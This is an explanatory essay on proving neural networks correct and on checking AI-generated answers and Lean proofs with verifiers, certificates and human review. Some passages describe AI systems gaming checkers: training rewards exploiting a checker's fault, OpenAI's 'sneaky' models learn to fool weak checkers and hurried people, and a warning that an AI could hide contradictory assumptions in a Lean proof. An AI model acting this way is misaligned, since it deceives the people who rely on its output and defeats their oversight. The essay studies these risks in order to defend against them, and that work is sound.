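Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone:

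h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the verifier has to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. This is true, because y is the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1. But the verifier can't prove it by adding the two neurons' ranges. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide because the calculation allows both neurons to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

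The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and y equals x. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x. In both cases, y is at most 1. But n neurons that can each be on or off may produce 2^n cases, and for 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10^90. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method that always reaches an answer can take exponential time.

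Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. A method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels out, leaving y ≤ 1 without splitting.

In deeper networks the lines leave gaps too, and small gaps can grow quickly from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges instead of lines for some of the intermediate layers, the final bounds changed by less than 6 in networks with four layers and by more than 700 in one with six. Leading verifiers combine lines with splitting but may still run out of time.

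### What verifiers could handle by 2026

The field holds an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. These are some of the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice on turning obeys a rule throughout a range of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
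| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region containing paraphrases of a sentence gets the right class | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays right if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 proved |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays right if one or more pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |

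VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Its results show that a verifier can handle many parameters when the range of inputs is small enough. But each proof covers only slight changes to one picture, so the network could still misclassify a different one. The collision-avoidance rules come closer to defining correct behaviour, and they are possible because five numbers describe each situation completely.

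The transformers are the networks in this test most similar to language models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that they are also harder to verify, partly because attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input, multiplies quantities that both vary with the input. The networks in this test are deliberately shallow and narrow. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, is more than five million times larger.

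Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs caution because the proposers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so a verifier that wrongly reported "proved" would probably not have been caught. Elsewhere in the main competition, the judges marked ten of ACT's results as incorrect, and even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result.

Verifiers are therefore part of the trusted base, much as Lean's kernel is. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every positive verdict to come with a proof that a separate program could check. That would also make it easier to rely on verifiers written by AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second, and none of Vibecheck's results counted as incorrect.

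### Finding the algorithm inside a network

Bound propagation treats the weights only as numbers. The alternative is to use mechanistic interpretability to work out what algorithm the weights implement, then base the proof on that algorithm.

Its best-known success is a small transformer trained to do modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Modular addition is addition on a loop, like adding hours on a clock. On a loop of 113 numbers, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

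The network had learned to treat each number as an angle. For an angle w, which is a whole multiple of 2π/113, it represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb. It then combines them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 55 + 71 and c = 13, the number in brackets is 113. This makes a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1, its highest possible value. With the smallest angle, c = 14 would score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore adds the scores for several angles, which separates the right answer from its neighbours.

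The network developed this method by itself during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how it first memorised the training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues inspected the network and saw the trigonometric method developing before this rise. Inspection can therefore reveal whether a network has learned a general rule or memorised a table, even when its score on familiar questions would be the same either way.

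The explanation wasn't a proof, though. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that it didn't show how one layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), did its part of the calculation. This network can be verified without an explanation, because there are only 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible questions and a computer can try them all.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

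In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network could make a proof of its accuracy shorter than trying every input. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences, which leaves about 13,000 mistakes each. A theorem that such a network is always right would be false, so they proved minimum accuracies instead.

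The networks work by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is a run of that program on one network's weights. The run makes up nearly all of the proof, so the number of arithmetic operations it performs is a good measure of the proof's length.

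| Proof strategy | Operations, roughly | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

In the second strategy, the program examines only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on all the simple sequences related to a more varied sequence, it is right on the varied sequence too. This makes the proof about four million times shorter. The guaranteed accuracy falls because the program has to count the network as wrong on any sequence where it can't show that the network is right.

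The shorter proofs use the worst case for each part of the network separately, even when those worst cases can't occur together. The tiny ReLU example had the same problem, since the calculation let both neurons equal 1. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

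A guarantee of 95.3% is far from a theorem prover's standard. Random testing would give a much better estimate of these networks' accuracy, but unlike a proof, it can be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

### Extending the method

Yip and colleagues studied the layer that the modular-addition research had left unexplained. Their networks used a related method, nicknamed the "pizza" algorithm, on a loop of 59 numbers. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve (an integral), with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. They could then put a useful limit on the error using only the weights, without running the layer on every pair of inputs. The interpretation also held for another 150 networks.

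The pizza algorithm differs from the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Two networks can therefore learn the same task in different ways, and a proof strategy designed for one may not work for the other. A strategy can carry over when the algorithm is the same. Gross and colleagues used their strategy on all 151 networks, so after retraining a network, its developers might only have to run the program again.

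Other researchers prove narrower claims. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extracts the part of a transformer that handles one task, then uses an automated solver to check claims about it, such as whether each connection is necessary. These claims cover a finite list of inputs and a limited choice of output tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about what parts of a network attend to when its input changes slightly, though these can be true even when the model gives the wrong answer. It extends the method to models as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

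### What changes at the size of a language model

Even a good explanation of a network leaves out many small contributions that look like noise. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified four of a network's matrices separately. The simplification caused little actual error, but a proof had to allow for the worst way the four errors could combine, which made the guarantee worthless.

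More layers make this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from features, which are interpretable patterns in a network's activity. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error limit by the most that the layer could magnify an error. If each of 50 layers could double an error, a limit of one millionth would grow to about a billion. Real errors may stay small, but the proof has to show why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

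Developers could instead train networks in which no layer magnifies differences much. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this would also prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a network needs to carry out an algorithm.

Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, if you start with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A chip that adds numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores, which could change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. This is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome, because a proof can include a margin for rounding. PyRAT, one of the verifiers in the competition, already does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

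Stating the theorem is much harder. Gross and colleagues' approach works for any aspect of performance that somebody can define formally, but nobody has a formal definition of "reasons correctly in English". Such a definition would have to specify what each sentence means, which unstated facts an argument may use and how large a step "it follows that" may cover. A proof also can't go through the possible inputs one by one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 texts of just 20 tokens.

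Correctness can be defined for a small part of the language. Traditional logic has 256 forms of syllogism, and a simple program can determine which are valid. Filling in these forms from a list of 1,000 nouns gives about 250 billion arguments in a fixed wording. A proof that a model judged all of them correctly would rule out belief bias in that wording, including the mistake about roses. It would not cover the same arguments in freer English.

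A complete definition would also make the proof less necessary. If a program could decide whether any English argument was valid, people could run it on each of the model's answers and reject the invalid ones. Proving the model correct would still let users know before asking that the answer would be right.

### What a verified part would be worth

If researchers found the part of a language model that adds whole numbers, they might be able to prove that it works for every pair of ten-digit numbers. There are about 10^20 such pairs, far too many to test, but a proof might not have to consider them separately. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers can split long additions into parallel calculations for each digit. Researchers could then check every combination of two digits, with and without a carried 1, at each of the ten positions (about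 2,000 cases) and prove that the model puts the digits together correctly.

This would prove that the verified part of the model doesn't follow a rule like quus for numbers in that range. It wouldn't guarantee that the whole model adds correctly in a long argument. Earlier layers might send the wrong numbers to the verified part, and later layers might override its result. Tanswell and Berg's imaginary model, which gets 2 + 2 wrong only on line 1,389 of a proof, could contain a perfect adder.

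A verified adder would also have a limited effect on the reliability of a whole argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, 300 of them additions, and the model gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time, independently. Making every addition perfect would raise the chance of a flawless argument from 37% to 50%. Developers could get the same improvement by having the model use a calculator, which is far easier to verify. For now, a verified adder would be more useful for understanding how a model works than for making its arguments reliable.

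## Checking each answer instead of trusting the model

Someone who needs one right answer doesn't need a proof that the whole model is correct, as long as they can check the answer. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 isn't prime by factoring it into 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding those factors, but anyone can check them with one long multiplication.

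The factors of 2^67 − 1 are a certificate, extra output that lets a simple program confirm an answer. They would be just as convincing if an unreliable language model had guessed them, because the program can multiply them and check the product. A model of any quality can therefore propose answers, as long as a small program that people understand decides which ones to accept.

### A quick test for a long calculation

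Some answers need no certificate, because a checker can test them with random numbers. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a famous example in the 1970s. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices, A and B, takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. Suppose a model claims that the product is C. As Alexandrova and Lei (2013) explain in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes, Freivalds's test works like this:

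1. Make a column r of n entries by flipping a coin for each one, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and accept C if the two results match.

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only n² multiplications, so the whole test takes 3n². The right product always passes. In the following example, the last number in C should be 50:

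```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The wrong product passes for half of the possible columns, and no wrong product can pass for more than half. To see why, let D = AB − C, so that C passes exactly when Dr is all zeros. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Suppose the coins have been flipped for every entry of r except entry j. Whatever the results, changing entry j from 0 to 1 changes row i of Dr by d, so that row can't be zero in both cases. C therefore fails the check for at least one result of the last coin flip.

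A wrong product passes k rounds, with new coin flips each time, with probability at most

(1/2)^k.

After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong product passes the check is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, those 20 rounds take six billion multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a trillion.

Like the Miller–Rabin bound, this bound covers every case, including a wrong product chosen by someone who knows the test, provided they can't predict the coin flips. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) describe removing the randomness while keeping the test faster than multiplication as a longstanding challenge, and they managed it only for products with a limited number of wrong entries.

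### Checking a program by asking it more questions

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in 1989. Their program checker takes a question x and a program P that is supposed to answer questions of that kind. It may also run P on other questions. With high probability, the checker must accept P's answer to x if P answers every question correctly, and must reject it if that answer is wrong. If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject the answer.

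In one of their examples, P has to decide whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If P answers "the same", the checker can ask it further questions to find a relabelling that makes them match, which is easy to verify. If P answers "different", the checker flips a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels and asks P whether the shuffled network matches G. If the networks are different, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin chose G. But if they are the same, a shuffled G looks just like a shuffled H, so P has only a one-in-two chance of agreeing with the coin in each round. After twenty rounds, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer is again less than one in a million.

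Random questions can also correct an answer. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how in 1990 for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Multiplying by 7 on a loop of 113 numbers is an example. Suppose a program does this perfectly except that it always gives 12 for 7 × 50, when the answer is 11. Instead of asking about 50, pick a random number r and calculate

P(50 + r) − P(r).

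With r = 20, the program gives 38 for 70 and 27 for 20, and the difference is 11. r and 50 + r are each equally likely to be any number on the loop, so the chance that either is the faulty one is at most 2 in 113. The majority answer from 11 such calculations is wrong less than once in 50 million times.

Ordinary voting would have meant asking about 50 eleven times and getting 12 every time. The method of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld avoids this kind of repeated error, but it needs an equation that connects the answer to one question with the answers to other, randomly chosen questions, and nobody has such an equation for the validity of arguments in English.

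### Models that supply their own proof

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to answer a question and also to convince a verifier that its answer is correct. The approach builds on interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover before deciding whether to accept a claim.

The verifier must be complete and sound. Completeness means that some honest prover can always get the verifier to accept the right answer. Soundness means that, for every question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most some small number s, however much computing power the prover has. A person proves both properties by analysing the verifier's design. A model is β-Self-Proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on questions from a given distribution. Such a model must answer correctly with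 probability at least β − s on that distribution.

Soundness holds for every question, whereas β is an average. If users ask harder questions than those in training, the model may fail to prove its answers more often, but the chance of accepting a wrong answer is still at most s.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it was right. A suitable certificate for the greatest common divisor g of a and b is a pair of whole numbers u and v such that

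ua + vb = g.

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. No one could produce a certificate for the wrong answer 9, because any sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

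Transcript Learning trains the model to imitate recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model produces its own exchanges and training reinforces the accepted ones. The second method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with Transcript Learning. Where certificates are hard to find, developers can choose a certificate first and then construct a question that it fits.

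*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* also proves that Transcript Learning produces a nearly perfect Self-Proving model from enough examples, though under simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real networks. In the divisor experiment, the verifier accepted 96% of the answers from a model trained on annotated transcripts, according to Papernotes. A user would know which answers were in the other 4% because the verifier would have rejected them.

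### Proposal, rejection, repair

A language model working with Lean uses the same division of labour. Suppose a model has to prove that roses need water, from the premises that all flowers need water (h1) and that roses are flowers (h2). It proposes:

```
fun x r => h1 x r
```

Lean rejects this. Its error message points out that r is a proof that x is a rose, where h1 requires a proof that x is a flower. The message becomes part of the text from which the model continues, and the model uses the other premise to repair the step:

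```
fun x r => h1 x (h2 x r)
```

Lean accepts the new version. The model's mistake delayed the proof by one attempt but did not affect the result. Lean's developers apply this principle in a public leaderboard for AI formalisation, where comparator automatically verifies every submitted solution.

A model can also write a program and prove once that it works, so that nobody has to check each result. De Moura's slides *Lean* (2026) show a theorem about lean-zip, the AI-written compression program. Under this theorem, decompressing a compressed file returns the original for every compression level and every file smaller than about a billion bytes.

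### What the model's error rate now costs

Suppose a proposal is wrong with probability q, the checker accepts a wrong proposal with probability s, and the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is wrong is

qs / (1 − q + qs),

and the model needs about 1/(1 − q) attempts. With Freivalds's test as the checker, and the worst possible wrong products, the results are as follows:

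| Wrong proposals | Average attempts | Accepted answer wrong, 20 rounds | Accepted answer wrong, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 120 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

A bad model gives a fallible checker more chances to accept a wrong answer, but ten more rounds of checking offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. Lean's kernel is deterministic, so running it again won't help if it has a bug like those found in 2026. If the kernel is sound, it never accepts a false formal statement, however many bad proofs a model submits.

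Checking each step also keeps errors from accumulating in long arguments. A model that gets 1% of its steps wrong has about a 0.004% chance of writing a thousand steps without a mistake. If a checker rejects each wrong step before the model continues, the model needs only about 1,010 proposals on average to get a thousand correct steps. Real proofs take more, because a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned step-by-step checker can exponentially improve weak generators. For example, a model whose proposed steps are right only 10% of the time has a 1 in 10^20 chance of writing a correct twenty-step solution without a checker. With a perfect checker, it would need 200 proposals on average.

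When a checker tests every proof, the model's errors waste time but don't lead people to accept false answers. If the model never finds a proof the checker accepts, the question stays open. A model that makes fewer errors can therefore answer more questions, but how far people can rely on the answers depends on the checker, so for questions of this kind the model's own error rate doesn't have to be as low as a prover's.

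### The price of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work this can take. Dozens of Claude agents used Prove2Me, a platform that maps theorem statements and their dependencies. Each agent picked a statement, wrote a Lean proof that could rely on the statements below it in the map, and submitted the proof. People occasionally set priorities, and the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem.

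The agents made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a file that failed because two things in Mathlib share the name Gamma. Claude traced the error and decided to use the full name. The agents also reviewed each other's statements, because time spent trying to prove a false lemma is wasted. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

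Prove2Me checked proofs separately, taking the statements each proof relied on as given. This can't rule out a circular argument, in which two theorems each depend on the other. So after the platform marked the final theorem as proved, Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single Lean project. The checking tools Comparator and nanoda also accepted the result.

The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. That total excludes several earlier attempts, which failed because the agents lost track of the project, though some code from those attempts survived. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs his own project to formalise the theorem. It has £1 million over five years and also aims to produce a readable guide and reusable code. In *FLT* (2026), on his Xena blog, he wondered whether Anthropic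 had spent more.

Checking the proof took much less time than writing it, but still required an unusually powerful computer. Buzzard first tried to compile the code on his own computer, inside a sandbox in case the AI-written code did something harmful, but the computer ran out of memory. Xena reports that he refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and that Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Anthropic reports that compiling it took 5 hours and 52 minutes on a similar machine, about a forty-fifth of the time the agents took to write it. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, but most people will have to rely on someone who has one.

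The proof also needs maintenance. By Claude's count, moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 meant individually repairing 5,672 proof files (19% of the total). Smaller projects cost far less. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, and the agents finished in three days.

### Reasoning alone or with a solver

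For short deductions, a symbolic tool may add little to a good model. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared models that reasoned in writing with models that translated each problem into first-order logic for a solver. Each model had one attempt per problem. On three standard tests totaling 1,400 problems, using a solver improved the accuracy of leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by less than one percentage point.

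The gap widened on longer problems. Wang and colleagues generated new problems that took up to 17 steps. On those with 14 to 17 steps, models with a solver retained 76.7% of their accuracy, compared with 62.2% for models reasoning alone. The solver also helped when the problems included irrelevant facts and rules.

These problems may have favoured the models that reasoned alone. Wang and colleagues tried to remove badly worded problems by discarding any on which a language model's answer differed from the solver's. This would also have removed some problems that language models find hard. Allowing only a single attempt also handicapped the solver. When a model wrote a formula that the solver couldn't read, the system guessed at random instead of returning the error for the model to fix.

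Most of the lost accuracy probably came from translation, because a solver that receives a correct translation doesn't become less reliable when a problem takes a few more steps. Small models often wrote invalid formulas, while larger ones wrote valid formulas that didn't match the original problem. In the second case the solver correctly answers a different question, so a tool call gives less assurance than a Lean proof of a statement that people have fixed in advance.

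### Where certificates run out

Many answers have no known short certificate. For example, a colouring proves that three colours are enough to colour a network so that no connected points match. But nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every network where three colours aren't enough, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. In theory, interactive proofs can check the answer to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But the theory allows the prover unlimited computing power, which a real model acting as the prover wouldn't have.

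Outside mathematics and software, often nobody can write the checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that Self-Proving models and related methods depend on hand-crafted verifiers. No program can confirm that a historian has weighed the sources fairly or that a doctor has chosen the best treatment. In such cases, Lean could check whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, but not whether the premises are true.

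Even a good checker can become less trustworthy when developers use it for training. Suppose a hard problem has a real proof that the model finds once in a million attempts, and the checker has a fault that the model hits once in 10,000 attempts. About 99% of the rewards will then go to attempts that exploit the fault, and training will make those attempts more common, even without any intent on the model's part.

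The soundness condition that Amit and colleagues use prevents this because it holds for every possible prover, including one with access to the verifier's code. A checker with a low average error on ordinary answers doesn't protect against it, since training changes which answers the checker receives. Most AI markers and all human markers are of this weaker kind.

### When people do the checking

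Tanswell and Berg think people are badly suited to checking a model's proofs. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's distinction between two ways of pairing people with machines. In a "centaur", the person makes the decisions and the machine helps, as when a chess grandmaster prepares with a computer. In a "reverse centaur", the machine makes the decisions and the person watches for mistakes, like a driver who must be ready to take over from a car's autopilot. Doctorow argues that people aren't capable of "eternal, perfect vigilance", and that code is harder to review when it is usually fine.

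Tanswell and Berg apply this to mathematics. Experts often judge a proof by its overall idea and by whether its methods suit the problem. They can trust the routine passages because competent authors rarely make mistakes there. But a model can make mistakes in any passage, and its fluent writing looks like the work of a careful author. Better models would make fewer errors, which would make it even harder for reviewers to stay alert.

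The evidence on how mathematicians read proofs is mixed. Tanswell and Berg cite studies in which mathematicians seemed to concentrate on the main ideas, but also eye-tracking research that suggests they read line by line. They cite several other studies indicating that referees often don't check thoroughly for correctness. Even careful readers may disagree. When Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians in 2013 whether a short calculus proof was valid, the mathematicians disagreed substantially.

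Experiments on visual search support the claim that rare errors are easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Proofs take much longer to check than images, so the percentages may be different for proofs.

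But the same figures also partly weaken the argument, because fewer errors get past reviewers in total when errors are rare, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. Out of 10,000 images, people would overlook about 350 tools when tools are common and 30 when they are rare. Human checking therefore adds less as models improve, but it doesn't make the results worse. Tanswell and Berg's main point still stands, that a reviewer's approval may not be enough to turn a model's output into mathematical justification.

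Fluency may matter more than rarity, because training can affect fluency directly. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained "helpful" models to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model would accept, and "sneaky" models to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Training a model to satisfy a weak checker may therefore also make it better at misleading people.

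Another round of Freivalds's test reduces the risk because it uses new coin flips. Rereading a proof doesn't reduce the risk in the same way, because a person who has misread a line may well repeat the mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the reviewer as a verifier who makes mistakes, whereas earlier work on the same approach assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds.

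Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep staff alert and measure how many they miss. Reviewers could similarly receive proofs with planted errors. They would then see errors more often, and the results would show how reliable their approval is, but only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as the model's own.

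## Whether the checked statement is the one that was meant

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement in the file follows from Lean's axioms. A person still has to decide whether that statement is the one they wanted to prove. Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example on Xena, in his November 2026 post about AI-written proofs. With different letters, it is this line of Lean, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

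```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for any x, y and z in ℕ when n is at least 3. This statement is false because ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be grammatical. Requiring x and y to be greater than zero would correct it.

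This mistake couldn't mislead anyone for long, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose somebody corrects the line but types x < 0 instead of x > 0. No natural number is less than zero, so the theorem now covers no cases and has a trivial proof. In a Lean community discussion in December 2025, Jason Rute warned that an AI could make a worthless proof look believable by putting contradictory assumptions before the theorem, though such tricks had been rare until then.

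### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard suggests asking four questions about any collection of Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses.
2. Does the code compile? Somebody has to run it, which may take a very powerful computer.
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? It might contain a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", or rely on an extra axiom.
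4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Running other kernels is the main protection.

A nearly finished proof doesn't pass the second test. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who was convinced he had solved a major problem because Lean marked only a few errors in his proof. But the work of repairing a proof grows faster than the number of errors, and the last few errors may contain the whole difficulty of the problem.

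Lean's developers give similar advice in *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference. It distinguishes honest attempts, where the writer wants a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem in a challenge file, and the AI supplies its proof in a separate solution file. According to Lean's description, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file, that it uses only axioms the user has allowed and that the kernel accepts it. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the solution file can't escape from its sandbox.

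Comparator helps with the last three questions but not the first, because it takes the challenge file as given. It does leave people less to read, since they can ignore the solution file and concentrate on the theorem and its definitions. If the proof uses extra axioms, they have to read those too, and Rute warns that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows that the four questions can have different answers. AI agents that write the Artificial Wasteland website asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now depended on an axiom that the pages had left out. In thirteen places, the website's text went beyond what the Lean files proved, which no kernel could have detected. AI agents found these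 cases by reading, so they may have missed others.

### Lean code without the main theorem

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts is a much larger example. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal proofs were still incomplete.

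One of the manuscripts, for instance, contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript. Buzzard calls that result impressive in itself, but checking it doesn't check the proof of the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, believes that the Lean code for a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation. Someone who reads only that a manuscript "comes with Lean code" can't tell whether the code checks the manuscript's main result.

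Axiom's classification of finite simple groups states the main theorem, but few people could tell at a glance whether it does so correctly. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including those of the sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those definitions.

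He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If Axiom had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the classification's list. The statement would then be false, and no proof could exist unless the kernel had a bug. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it puts extra groups on the list, because the statement would then be weaker than the real classification and still provable.

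People can also test a definition by proving known facts about the object it defines. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of that group that gives any other number must be wrong. They can also have a second team write the definition independently and then prove in Lean that the two versions agree.

### A prover that proved the wrong theorems

The OpenAI and Axiom examples don't show how often an AI mistranslates a statement. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) measured this by testing Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover for Lean, on 823 problems from a classic collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Aristotle produced complete proofs that compiled for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements had the right meaning. So at least 30% of the problems must have ended with a valid proof of the wrong statement.

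One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance an object of any whole-number weight in exactly one way, if they may go on either side of the scale. An object of weight 5, for example, balances the 9 when the 1 and the 3 are placed beside the object. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out the claim that there is only one. On another problem, Aristotle proved some preliminary results but never stated the main theorem.

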